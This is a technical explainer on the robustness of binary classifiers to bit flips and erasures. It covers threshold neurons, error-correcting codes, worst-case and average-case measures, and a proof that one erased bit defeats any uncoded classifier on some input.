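# Worst-case and average-case robustness of classifiers under bounded input corruption, and when a worst-case guarantee needs added redundancy

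## Classifiers on bits, and two ways to corrupt their input

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input. A spam filter labels an email "spam" or "not spam", and a car's vision system labels an image "stop sign" or something else. A classifier is robust if it keeps giving the correct label when part of the input changes or goes missing. Some of these changes are accidental, as when a camera pixel dies, and others are made by people who want the wrong label. When the input is a string of bits, we can measure robustness exactly by counting how many bits can change before the label does.

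Worst-case robustness requires the correct label on every possible input, no matter which bits are corrupted, up to a fixed number. Average-case robustness concerns a randomly drawn input, though an adversary still chooses which bits to change. It is measured by how much change the adversary needs on average to cause an error, or by the share of inputs on which a given amount is enough. The two kinds of robustness can differ greatly. Without redundancy, meaning bits beyond those needed to tell the possible inputs apart, a classifier that accepts every bit string and gives more than one label always has some input on which losing a single bit causes an error, but it may still be hard to fool on most other inputs.

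### The threshold neuron

Here it is more convenient to write bits as +1 and −1 than as the usual 0 and 1. *CodNN* (Raviv, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, so that the "exclusive or" of two bits becomes their product. A classifier on n bits is then a function that assigns a label to each of the 2ⁿ strings of +1s and −1s. If there are only two labels, they can also be written as +1 and −1. Binary inputs are common in computer security, where a detector of malicious PDF files may use several hundred bits, each recording whether a particular structure occurs in the file.

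The simplest classifier of this kind is the threshold neuron. It multiplies each bit by a fixed number, the bit's weight, adds up the results, subtracts a constant θ and outputs the sign of what remains:

f(x) = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − θ)

The sign of 0 counts as +1. Neural networks consist of many such units in layers. Most current networks replace the sign function with a smooth or piecewise linear function so that gradient-based training works. Raviv and colleagues keep the sign function because it allows exact guarantees.

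Their small example is handy for almost everything that follows. It has three input bits, weights 1, 1 and −1, and θ = 0, so it computes sign(x₁ + x₂ − x₃). These are its eight inputs and outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ + x₂ − x₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 3 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
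| −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The neuron takes a majority vote among x₁, x₂ and −x₃. It outputs +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. The sum is odd when no bit is missing, so a tie is impossible. When a bit is missing, the sum can be 0, and the output is then +1 by the convention for sign(0).

### Flips, erasures and the budget

A bit flip replaces a bit with its opposite, and an erasure removes it. A missing bit adds nothing to the neuron's sum, so erasing a bit has the same effect as setting it to 0.

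The input (+1, +1, +1) has weighted sum 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Flipping x₁ gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which changes the output to −1. Erasing x₁ gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the output stays at +1. An erasure shifts the sum by the absolute value of the bit's weight, and a flip shifts it by twice as much.

No classifier can withstand unlimited corruption, because erasing every bit leaves nothing to classify. A guarantee therefore specifies a budget, which is the largest number of flips or erasures the classifier must withstand. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) let an adversary delete up to K features of each input, where a feature is a single entry such as a pixel or a word count. In *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) use a more flexible budget. They give each feature an importance value and let the adversary remove any set of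 features whose total value stays within a limit. A plain count is the special case in which every value is 1.

Two distances are useful for counting corruptions. The Hamming distance between two bit strings is the number of positions in which they differ, so (+1, +1, +1) and (+1, −1, −1) are at Hamming distance 2. It suits flips, each of which moves a string by 1, but it doesn't naturally cover erasures, because an erased bit becomes 0, which is not one of the two bit values. The l1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in each position, handles both. A flip takes +1 to −1 and moves the input by 2, while an erasure takes +1 to 0 and moves it by 1. If t erasures and s flips affect different positions, the input moves by exactly t + 2s. The eight inputs of the example are the corners of a cube with sides of length 2. A flip moves an input along an edge to the next corner,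 and an erasure moves it to the midpoint of the edge. Between two intact bit strings, the l1 distance is twice the Hamming distance.

The l1 distance also measures how safe a given input is. A threshold neuron has a boundary, the set of points where the weighted sum equals θ, and corruption has to carry the input to that boundary or across it to change the output. The cheapest way to shift the sum is to spend all the movement on the bit with the largest weight. The l1 distance from an input x to the boundary is therefore

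|w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − θ| ÷ (the largest |wᵢ|)

In the example, every weight has size 1, so the distance is the absolute value of the sum in the table. Six inputs are at distance 1 and two are at distance 3. The input (+1, +1, −1), at distance 3, keeps its label under any single flip because the sum falls from 3 to 1, which is still positive. Any two flips lower the sum to −1 and change the label.

Real losses do not always fit the definition of an erasure. Globerson and Roweis point out that a deleted feature may be visibly missing, take a random value, or fall to some constant. They model deletion as setting the feature to zero, and give dead pixels and missing spam words as examples. An email that never contained the word also has a word count of zero, so the deletion leaves no trace. If the input is a bit that records whether the word is present, deleting the word counts as a flip here. If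 the bits are +1 and −1, a deletion that sets a bit to 0 is visible because no intact input contains a 0. In the medical case that Dekel and colleagues describe, a test that nobody performed leaves a visible gap in the patient's record, while a contaminated blood sample produces wrong results that look like any others.

### Redundancy and error-correcting codes

Damage is much easier to repair when the receiver can see where it is. In coding theory, the mathematics of reliable communication and storage, an erasure is an error whose location the receiver knows but whose correct value it does not (Seroussi, 2008, *Introduction to Channel Coding*). After a flip, the receiver knows neither.

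If every bit string is a legitimate input, flipping a bit turns one legitimate input into another, and the corruption can't be detected from the result. Redundancy makes some corruption detectable by leaving most strings unused. An encoder turns each input into a longer string before any corruption occurs. The strings it can produce are called codewords, and together they form a code. The code's minimum distance, d, is the smallest Hamming distance between any two codewords.

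The most obvious example is the threefold repetition code, which sends +1 as (+1, +1, +1) and −1 as (−1, −1, −1). These two codewords differ in all three positions, so d = 3. The decoder recovers the original bit by taking the majority. One flip leaves two correct copies out of three, so the majority is still correct, but two flips make it wrong. Two erasures leave one correct copy, which is enough because the erased positions are marked as missing and the decoder can ignore them.

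The code also helps against random damage. If each copy flips independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³ (Mazumdar, 2017, *Coding Theory and Applications*). For p = 0.1 that is 0.028, less than a third of the error rate without the code. The code triples the input length, so the three bits of the example neuron become nine.

A parity bit adds far less redundancy. The encoder appends one check bit to the whole string, equal to the product of the data bits. If the bits are written as 0s and 1s, every codeword has an even number of 1s. For two data bits, the codewords are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Changing one data bit also changes the check bit, so any two codewords differ in at least two places and d = 2.

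Suppose the data are (+1, −1, +1). The check bit is −1 and the codeword is (+1, −1, +1, −1). If the second bit is erased, the product of the other three is (+1)(+1)(−1) = −1, which is the lost value. This works for any single erasure, including the check bit, because the bits of a codeword always multiply to +1. A single flip changes the product to −1, so the decoder can detect the error, but it cannot determine which bit to restore because a flip in any of the four positions would have the same effect.

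One rule covers both codes. A code with minimum distance d allows recovery from any t erasures and s flips together whenever

t + 2s < d

In Seroussi's account, correcting an error takes two units of distance and correcting an erasure takes one. The repetition code, with d = 3, can correct two erasures or one flip, but not one of each, because that would leave one right copy and one wrong one. The parity code, with d = 2, can correct a single erasure but no flips.

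The l1 distance uses these same weights, which gives a short proof. Any two distinct codewords differ in at least d positions, so their l1 distance is at least 2d. Corruption moves the true codeword by t + 2s, which is less than d. If another codeword were at least as close to the damaged string, the two codewords would be less than 2d apart, which is impossible. A decoder that picks the nearest codeword therefore recovers the true one.

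The rule is also tight. If two codewords differ in exactly d positions and t + 2s = d, an adversary can erase t of those positions and flip s of the remaining 2s. The result is equally far from both codewords, so no decoder can determine which was the original.

A classifier only has to output the right label, so it doesn't need to recover the whole input. Raviv and colleagues therefore omit the decoder and feed the coded string directly into a neuron with suitably changed weights. With one parity bit as a fourth input, the example neuron withstands any single erasure. Redundancy can also occur naturally in the features. An email may contain many words that each suggest spam, so losing a few does not matter much. Dekel and colleagues call such redundancy among the features "a necessary prerequisite" for their method.

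### Where the question comes from

Engineering work on this question goes back to von Neumann (1952), *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures given at the California Institute of Technology and published in 1956. Von Neumann wanted to build reliable machines from parts that sometimes fail at random, and proposed running three copies of a machine and taking the majority of their outputs. Repeating this step controls errors only if the component that takes the majority itself fails less than one time in six. Deliberate corruption became a prominent concern around 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, showed that an attacker could easily get malicious PDF files past learned detectors. In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues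 (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found hardly visible changes to images that made neural networks misclassify them, and called the results "adversarial examples". Theorists are still working out how common these are. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, have them at essentially the smallest possible distance when their weights are random. Raviv, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Robustness of Neural Networks through Fourier Stabilization*, connect the two lines of work. They raise the average robustness of neurons without adding bits, and remark in their closing discussion that average-case robustness suits malware detection better, while worst-case robustness matters for critical applications such as neuromorphic computing, in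 which the hardware itself imitates networks of neurons. They give no argument for this pairing, and the claim about malware is questionable because people who write malware choose their files deliberately.

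## Who chooses the input and who chooses the corruption

A malware author picks a file and then edits it until the detector misses it. A memory chip holds whatever its owner stores, and random faults flip some of the bits. The two cases differ in the source of both the input and the corruption. The terms "worst case" and "average case" don't distinguish the choice of input from the choice of corruption, although one can be deliberate while the other is random.

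The input and the corruption can each be random or chosen by an adversary, which gives four combinations. Let f be a classifier on n bits, and assume for now that its answer on the intact input is correct. Let r(x) be the smallest number of bit flips that changes the answer on x, and let k be the most flips an adversary may make. Let N(x) be x after random corruption, for example after flipping each bit independently with probability 1%.

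| | Chosen corruption, up to k flips | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen input** | Is r(x) > k for every x? | The minimum over x of Pr[f(N(x)) = f(x)] |
| **Random input** | Pr[r(x) > k], over random x | Pr[f(N(x)) = f(x)], over random x and random N |

In the left-hand column, the top entry is worst-case robustness, which a classifier either has or lacks, and the bottom entry is average-case robustness, which is measured as a share of inputs. Both entries in the right-hand column are forms of random-noise robustness.

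Without a budget, the worst-case measure is the minimum of r(x) over all inputs, and the average-case measure is its expectation, E[r(x)]. For the neuron sign(x₁ + x₂ − x₃), changing the output takes one flip for six of the eight inputs and two flips for the other two, so the worst-case measure is 1 and the average-case measure is 1.25. With a budget of one flip, a quarter of the inputs are robust, meaning that no single flip changes their output.

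*Robust neural computation from error correcting codes* (Raviv, 2021) distinguishes two adversaries, both of which choose the corruption. The worst-case adversary can also choose which input to attack, while the average-case adversary receives a uniformly random one. Raviv and colleagues use the same average-case adversary but measure the mean l1 distance to the boundary.

The order of moves matters too. In the model of Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, nature draws an input, the adversary looks at it and picks the worst of a limited set of corruptions, and the classifier sees only the result. The risk is therefore the expectation of a maximum:

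Risk(h) = E over x of [ the maximum, over corruptions z allowed for x, of loss(h(z), true label of x) ]

An adversary who must choose the corruption before seeing the input is weaker than one who sees it first. Attias and colleagues point out that Globerson and Roweis studied deleted features both when the missing set may depend on the input and when it may not.

### Four functions on 101 bits

Four simple functions of 101 bits show how much robustness can differ between the combinations. Majority outputs the more common bit value. AND outputs 1 only if all 101 bits are 1. Parity outputs 1 if the number of 1s is odd. The last function copies the first bit and ignores the other hundred. When the input is random, it is drawn uniformly, and random noise flips each bit with probability 1%.

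| | Fewest flips needed on any input | Mean flips needed | Inputs that one flip overturns | Chance that noise changes the answer, worst input | Same, random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 4.5 | 16% | 27% | 5.4% |
| AND | 1 | 50.5 | almost none | 64% | almost zero |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 100% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Copy one bit | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1% | 1% |

These functions all have the same worst-case robustness, because each has some input on which a single flip changes the output. They differ only in the other columns.

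The majority figures follow from the winning side's lead, S. With 101 voters, S is always odd, and each flip on the winning side lowers it by 2, so overturning the result takes (S + 1)/2 flips. For random votes, the mean lead is 101 × C(100, 50)/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8.04, where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 items from 100. The mean number of flips is about 4.5. A single flip overturns the result on the 15.8% of inputs where the lead is exactly 1. The mean l1 distance to the boundary equals the mean lead, 8.04. This is one less than twice the mean number of flips, because the last flip changes the lead from 1 to −1, one vote past the tie.

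An adversary who must choose which bit to flip before seeing the input can change the result on 8% of inputs, compared with 16% for one who sees the input first. When the lead is 1, flipping the chosen bit changes the result only if that bit is among the 51 on the winning side.

Random noise at 1% flips no bits 36% of the time and exactly one bit 37% of the time. Over all cases, majority's answer has a 5.4% chance of changing. As the number of voters grows at the same noise rate, that chance rises towards arccos(0.98)/π, about 6.4%. On an input with a lead of 1, the chance is 27%, so the answer is far more likely to change on a chosen input than on a typical one, even when the corruption is random.

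A ranking of functions by one measure of robustness can't replace a ranking by another. An adversary can change the output of either parity or the copying function with one flip on any input. Under random noise, parity changes whenever the number of flips is odd, which happens 43.5% of the time, while the copying function changes only if the noise flips the one bit it copies. The copying function is also more robust than majority under random noise, although an adversary needs many more flips on average to change majority.

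AND has by far the best average. To change its output from 0 to 1, the adversary has to flip every zero in the input, and a random input has about fifty. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives the exact mean for an AND of m bits as m/2 + 2⁻ᵐ. But this AND outputs 0 on all except one of its 2¹⁰¹ inputs, so it is nearly a constant function, and no corruption can change the output of a constant function. A high mean distance is therefore only informative alongside some check that the classifier performs its task. Majority, parity and the copying function can be compared more fairly because each outputs 1 on exactly half the inputs.

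The average also depends on which inputs are likely. If each bit is 1 with probability 99% instead of 50%, the input to AND contains about one zero on average, and the mean number of flips falls from 50.5 to about 1.4. The worst case stays the same.

The same problem arises with real data, since nobody can average over every possible photograph. According to Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, researchers usually compute each test example's distance to the nearest error, then report the mean as "mean-case robustness" or the minimum as "worst-case robustness". Both depend on the sample. Removing the most fragile example can change the minimum, and a test set full of easy examples raises the mean. Giraudon and colleagues propose giving less weight to easy examples, with easiness measured by the classifier's own loss. This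 makes classifiers easier to compare, but a minimum over a test set is still not a guarantee for every input.

### When "average-case" means random noise

Many papers use "average-case" in a different sense. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) fixes the input and averages over corruptions. It measures the probability that the classifier gives the same answer after random noise, usually Gaussian, is added to the input. It compares a point A, where the classifier is right on 99% of the surrounding region, with a point B, where it is right on only 1%. An adversary can cause an error at either point, so both fail a yes-or-no test of worst-case robustness, but ordinary noise will nearly always cause an error at B and rarely at A.

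Han and colleagues recommend the measure for understanding and debugging models, and adversarial robustness for security. Estimating the measure by sampling took about 10,000 noisy copies of each image for two small image networks, so they derived formulas instead. For a linear classifier with two labels, the probability is Φ(c/(σ‖u‖)), where c is the classifier's score at the input, u is its weight vector, σ is the size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since c/‖u‖ is the input's distance to the decision boundary, that distance also determines robustness to random noise of a given size, at least for linear classifiers under Gaussian noise.

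Other work bounds this probability. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) fixes an input and seeks to certify that noise causes a misclassification with at most some small probability. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) randomises both the input and the corruption. It proposes a guarantee that the network has at most a small chance of treating a random pair of nearby inputs inconsistently. A network can meet such a guarantee and still be easy for an adversary to defeat, because its failures may be rare but simple to find.

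### Between random and chosen corruption

Noise that is partly random and partly chosen can be nearly as harmful as fully chosen noise. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) wanted to explain why networks were fairly resistant to random noise even though tiny adversarial changes could fool them. They defined a semi-random regime, in which the adversary may choose any change within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The adversary is unrestricted when m = d and limited to a single random direction when m = 1, where robustness is how far the input must move along that direction before its label changes.

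When the adversary can choose any change within a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space, the smallest harmful change is roughly √(d/m) times the straight-line distance to the boundary. A change in a single random direction has to be about √d times as long as the shortest harmful change, because in a space of many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest route to the boundary. In 10,000 dimensions that factor is about 100. If the adversary can choose within a random subspace of 100 dimensions, the factor drops to 10, and a change of that size may still be too small to notice in an image. The result holds for linear classifiers, and for others if the boundary is flat enough. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extended the √d rule for linear classifiers to further kinds of noise, provided that the weights are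 themselves random.

A majority vote over bits shows a similar effect. Suppose 55 bits are on one side and 46 on the other, so that five well-chosen flips overturn the result. Five random flips overturn it only if all five land on the winning side, which happens 4.4% of the time. If an adversary can choose which bits to flip, but only from ten selected at random, about a tenth of the input, the attack succeeds whenever at least five of the ten are on the winning side, which happens 74% of the time.

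A different compromise keeps the noise random but demands that nearly all of it be harmless. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call an input a failure only if more than a share ρ of random corruptions cause an error. The quantity to minimise is

Pr over x of [ Pr over N of ( f(N(x)) ≠ correct label ) > ρ ]

This is called probabilistic robustness, though some later papers use the name only for the inner probability. For majority on 101 bits under 1% noise, 84% of inputs pass at a tolerance of ρ = 10%, 69% at 5% and 55% at 1%. An input needs a lead of at least 7 votes to pass at 1%.

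Allowing a small positive tolerance ρ can avoid much of the extra error that comes with requiring perfect robustness. For two bell-shaped clouds of data points and a linear classifier, Robey and colleagues prove that the extra error from probabilistic robustness, over the best achievable error on clean data, shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, but does not vanish at ρ = 0. As in the semi-random regime, corruptions that push straight towards the boundary make up a tiny share of all corruptions, so ignoring them gives up little robustness.

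Their training method draws random corruptions of each example and concentrates on the worst ones. It minimises the conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the loss over the worst share ρ of outcomes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, they changed each colour value by at most 8/255:

| Training method | Correct on clean images | Correct on at least 99% of random changes | Correct against a strong attack |
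|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches step by step for a harmful change to an input, and adversarial training trains the network on inputs altered in this way. The probabilistically robust network withstands nearly all random changes on 88.55% of images, but an adversary defeats it on more than 99% because the adversary can search for the rare changes that still fool it.

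A later study, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared 13 training methods across 229 models. In most cases, adversarial training improved resistance to random noise more than methods designed for that purpose, and it also improved resistance to attacks. The specialised methods kept higher accuracy on clean images. The noise result seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 results above, where the specialised method leads by six points. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because images that the network misclassifies even without noise count as failures. Dividing each score by clean accuracy gives about 98% for adversarial training and 94% for the specialised method, which reverses the order.

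*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) combines the two approaches. It generates adversarial examples but gives less weight to the most extreme ones, and reports consistent gains under random noise. Its supporting theorem reduces to Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance of an error by the mean loss under the noise divided by the smallest loss an error can have. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, any error has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69. The target is thus the mean loss under random noise, and the weights correct for oversampling harmful cases.

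All of this assumes that the noise distribution is known. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) assumes only that its mean and covariance are known. The method averages the loss over the worst fraction ε of outcomes, then takes the largest such average across all distributions with that mean and covariance. The corruption is still drawn at random, but from the least favourable of these distributions.

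In the majority example, such caution requires a larger original lead. Under 1% noise, the original winner's lead has a mean of 0.98 times its original value and a standard deviation of 2. If the noise is known to flip bits independently, an original lead of 7 is enough to keep the average lead in the worst 1% of outcomes positive. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, the original lead has to be 21.

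Tail averages are most useful when some errors are worse than others, for example when a controller can steer slightly or far off course. If an answer is either right or wrong, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases can be calculated from the probability of error, so it adds no information. A quantile is a simpler alternative. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, estimate a level that the network's mean squared error stays below in 95% of noisy trials. This measure is easy to compute and needs only the network's inputs and outputs, but it doesn't reflect how large the errors are in the other 5%.

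### Three meanings of failure

So far a failure has mostly meant a changed answer. A changed answer can be right, however, and an unchanged one can be wrong. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions that earlier papers had used side by side. Write h for the classifier, c for the true label, x for the original input and x′ for the corrupted one:

- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's answer changes.
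- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the corrupted input.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer is wrong for the original input.

They can differ even when the input has only two bits. Suppose the true label is 1 whenever the first bit is 1, but a classifier has learned to predict 1 only when both bits are 1.

| Original → corrupted | Classifier's answers | True labels | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
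|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 → 01 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | failure | no failure | failure |
| 00 → 10 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | no failure | failure | no failure |
| 10, left intact | 0 | 1 | no failure | failure | failure |

In the top row, the true label changes and the classifier's output changes to match, but two of the definitions still count this as a failure. In the middle row, the true label changes and the classifier's output stays the same.

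The gap can be large even for an accurate classifier. Suppose the true label is 1 when the first 10 of 101 bits are all 1, but the classifier outputs 1 only when all 101 are 1. It is wrong on only about one random input in a thousand. Changing its prediction takes 50.5 flips on average, and making the prediction differ from the original input's true label takes nearly as many. Making it differ from the corrupted input's true label takes only about 5, because the adversary can set the first ten bits to 1, which makes the true label 1 while the classifier still outputs 0. Diochnos and colleagues show that a classic learning algorithm, FIND-S, often produces conjunctions that require too many bits, as this one does. It starts by requiring every bit to be 1 and drops a requirement only when a positive example contradicts it.

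The definitions agree if the classifier is right on the original input and the corruption doesn't change the true label. The second condition is reasonable for a photograph with a few altered pixels, but it fails for majority when the lead is 1, because flipping a vote on the winning side changes the winner. A classifier that computes majority perfectly has no error region, so its robustness is infinite under the error-region definition, but it is 4.5 flips under the other two.

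Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error region as the default because it alone guarantees that the adversary has caused a real mistake. Whether it is the right choice depends on what the corruption does to the thing being classified. If a fault flips a bit in memory, the stored image still shows what it showed before, so the classifier should still give the original label. But if a malware author edits a file so heavily that it becomes harmless, a detector that now calls it harmless is correct. Raviv and colleagues use prediction change even though their experiments include malware detection. This criterion doesn't require knowing the true label of the altered input, but it can count an edit that makes the file harmless as a successful attack.

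## Why one erased bit defeats any uncoded classifier on some input

If a function accepts all bit strings and gives more than one label, as majority, AND, parity and the copying function do, then flipping a single bit changes the label of some input. Erasing that bit therefore forces an error on some input, whatever the classifier does with the damaged string.

### The proof

Suppose a task on n bits in which all 2ⁿ strings can occur and the correct label is not always the same. Then there are two inputs with different correct labels. If we change the first into the second one bit at a time, the correct label must change at some step. The strings just before and after that step, a and b, have different correct labels but differ in only one bit.

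Erasing the only bit where a and b differ turns both into the same damaged string. Whatever label the classifier gives that string is wrong for at least one of them, because a and b have different correct labels.

The example neuron, sign(x₁ + x₂ − x₃), outputs +1 for (+1, +1, +1) and −1 for (−1, +1, +1). Erasing x₁ turns both inputs into (0, +1, +1), where the sum is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Because sign(0) counts as +1, the neuron then outputs +1 for both, which is correct for the first input and wrong for the second. If sign(0) counted as −1, the neuron would be wrong for the first input instead.

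Flipping x₁ does more harm than erasing it, because a flip turns each of these inputs into the other. A classifier that is right on both intact inputs is therefore wrong on both after the flip.

The proof guarantees at least one bad input, but the number depends on the function. The example's eight inputs form the corners of a cube, and six of its twelve edges join corners with different labels. These six edges form a ring through six corners. Each one corresponds to a damaged string that could have come from either end, so any rule for handling damaged strings must misclassify at least one of the two inputs. It takes at least three corners to touch all six edges, so every rule leaves at least three of the eight inputs vulnerable to an erasure. The neuron's own rule achieves this minimum, failing only on (+1, −1, +1), (−1, +1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1).

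For an AND of 101 bits, a classifier that outputs 0 whenever a bit is missing fails only on the string of all 1s, which is one input in 2¹⁰¹. For parity, any two inputs that differ in one bit have different labels and look identical once that bit is erased, so at least half of all inputs must be vulnerable.

Bad inputs are also easy to find. An adversary who knows two inputs with different labels can test the string halfway along the walk between them, keep the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeat. With 1,000 bits, about ten tests are enough to find a neighbouring pair with different labels.

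### Why a larger or better-trained classifier doesn't help

Raviv and colleagues state this result for threshold neurons in Lemma 2 of *CodNN*. They call a neuron r-robust if it gives the right output under any t erasures and s flips with t + 2s ≤ r. According to the lemma, a nonconstant neuron with uncoded input is only 0-robust, so it has no guarantee against even one erasure.

The proof is geometric. Two neighbouring inputs with different outputs lie on opposite sides of the neuron's boundary, so the boundary crosses the edge between them. Erasing the bit in which they differ moves either input to the midpoint of that edge. Wherever the boundary crosses the edge, the midpoint is on the wrong side for one of the two inputs.

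The lemma is about a neuron that treats a missing bit as 0, but the argument in the previous section doesn't assume this. The classifier may be a lookup table or a network with billions of weights, and it may know exactly which bit is missing and have a separate rule for every pattern of missing bits. More training data, a vote among many networks, or a program that guesses the missing bit can't help, because the damaged string is the same for both originals. Even a classifier that is perfect on intact inputs fails. The same walk works for pixels with 256 brightness levels, changing one pixel at a time.

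### What it costs to escape

The proof assumes that every string can occur, every input must get the right label, any bit can be erased, no redundancy has been added to the input, and the classifier must always answer. Dropping any one of these assumptions can make a guarantee possible, but doing so has a drawback.

One erased bit may not defeat a classifier if some strings never occur. If the example neuron only ever receives (+1, +1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1), any one surviving bit identifies the input, so a suitable classifier can withstand two erasures. A single erasure makes an error unavoidable only when two possible inputs with different labels differ in only that bit. A later section looks at data that keep such inputs apart. The guarantee then depends on the data, and it no longer holds if somebody can submit strings from the gap between the classes.

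One erased bit can cause errors on only a tiny fraction of inputs for AND, but on a large fraction for parity. Even a tiny fraction matters if an adversary chooses the input, because the adversary can pick one of those inputs every time.

Protecting some of the bits from loss also works, but it must cover every bit that ever affects the label. If changing a bit alters the label on even one input, then losing that bit makes two inputs with different labels indistinguishable. The copying function therefore needs only one of its 101 bits protected, while majority needs all of them. If the lost bit is random, some functions do much better. An AND classifier can output 1 whenever the 100 surviving bits are all 1. It then errs only on inputs with a single 0, and only if that 0 is the lost bit, which has a 1 in 101 chance. Parity does no better with random loss, because its label can't be determined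 when any bit is missing.

*CodNN* addresses this by adding redundancy before any bit is lost. With a parity bit, (+1, +1, +1) becomes (+1, +1, +1, +1) and (−1, +1, +1) becomes (−1, +1, +1, −1). The two strings still differ after x₁ is erased, and the coded neuron sign(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + r), where r is the parity bit, outputs +1 for the first and −1 for the second. The parity bit must be computed from the intact input, because it would be the same for both inputs if computed after the erasure. By Lemma 2, any solution needs at least one extra bit.

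Finally, the classifier could decline to answer. In the example, it would have to abstain on the six ambiguous damaged strings and could answer the other six correctly. It would never be wrong after one erasure, but an adversary could force it to abstain on six of the eight inputs. Guarding against flips requires much more abstention, because a flipped string looks like an intact one. To be safe against one flip, the classifier would have to abstain on those six inputs even when they were intact, and a parity classifier would have to abstain on every input.

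*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) points to a line of work in which allowing a learner to abstain gives guarantees on arbitrary test inputs. The learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution, and the two distributions can be completely different. The goal is to make few errors on the test inputs while rarely abstaining on inputs from the training distribution, with no limit on how often the learner abstains on the test inputs.

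### Tossing a coin

A randomised classifier can have some chance of being right on either possible original. Suppose it answers +1 to (0, +1, +1) with probability p. It is then right with probability p if the original was (+1, +1, +1), and with probability 1 − p if it was (−1, +1, +1). These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2. Setting p = 1/2 makes the smaller one as large as possible.

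These are the results for the example when the adversary may erase any one bit:

| Response to an ambiguous string | Inputs at risk | Effect of the worst erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Always output +1 | 3 of 8 | Wrong every time |
| Toss a fair coin | 6 of 8 | Wrong half the time |
| Abstain | 6 of 8 | No answer |

The coin helps only against an adversary who has to choose the input and the erasure without knowing how the coin will fall. If the adversary can keep trying with fresh coin tosses, the attack succeeds after two attempts on average. The coin does not improve the average error rate, because the chance of an error on a random input is 3/8 under either of the first two rules.

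### When the correct rule has to be learned

The erasure proof holds even if the classifier knows the correct label of every intact input. A learner that has only labelled examples faces a further difficulty, because corruption can produce strings unlike any of them. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that a single flipped bit can defeat almost any such learner if the data can follow any distribution.

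They measure failure by the robust risk. Let c be the true labelling rule, h the learned classifier, D the distribution of inputs and ρ the budget of flips. Then

R(h, c) = Pr over x from D of [ h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z within ρ flips of x ]

This uses the error-region definition of failure. Under that definition, a classifier identical to c has zero risk, so the impossibility result from the erasure proof doesn't apply.

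The journal version of *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) explains why it avoids the corrupted-instance definition of risk, which scores predictions on corrupted inputs against the original label. Under that definition, even the true rule can do badly. For an AND of k bits, with uniformly random inputs and a budget of one flip, the true rule has a risk of (k + 1)/2ᵏ, while a classifier that always outputs 0 has a risk of 1/2ᵏ. With k = 3, these risks are 50% and 12.5%.

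A concept class is the set of rules that might be the true one. An algorithm learns the class efficiently and robustly if, whichever rule is true, it reaches a low robust risk with high probability from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with n and with the required accuracy and confidence. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for every distribution, even against a single bit flip, unless the class is trivial. This means the class contains only one rule, or two rules that disagree on every input, in which case one example is enough to identify the true rule.

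The simplest case involves two copying functions. Let c₁ copy the first bit and c₂ copy the second, and suppose that the first two bits are always equal in the data. Choose the true rule by a coin toss. Every example has the same label under both rules, so no amount of data reveals which is true. But if an adversary flips the first bit of any input, the rules disagree, and whatever h outputs is wrong for one of them. It follows that

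R(h, c₁) + R(h, c₂) ≥ R(c₁, c₂) = 1

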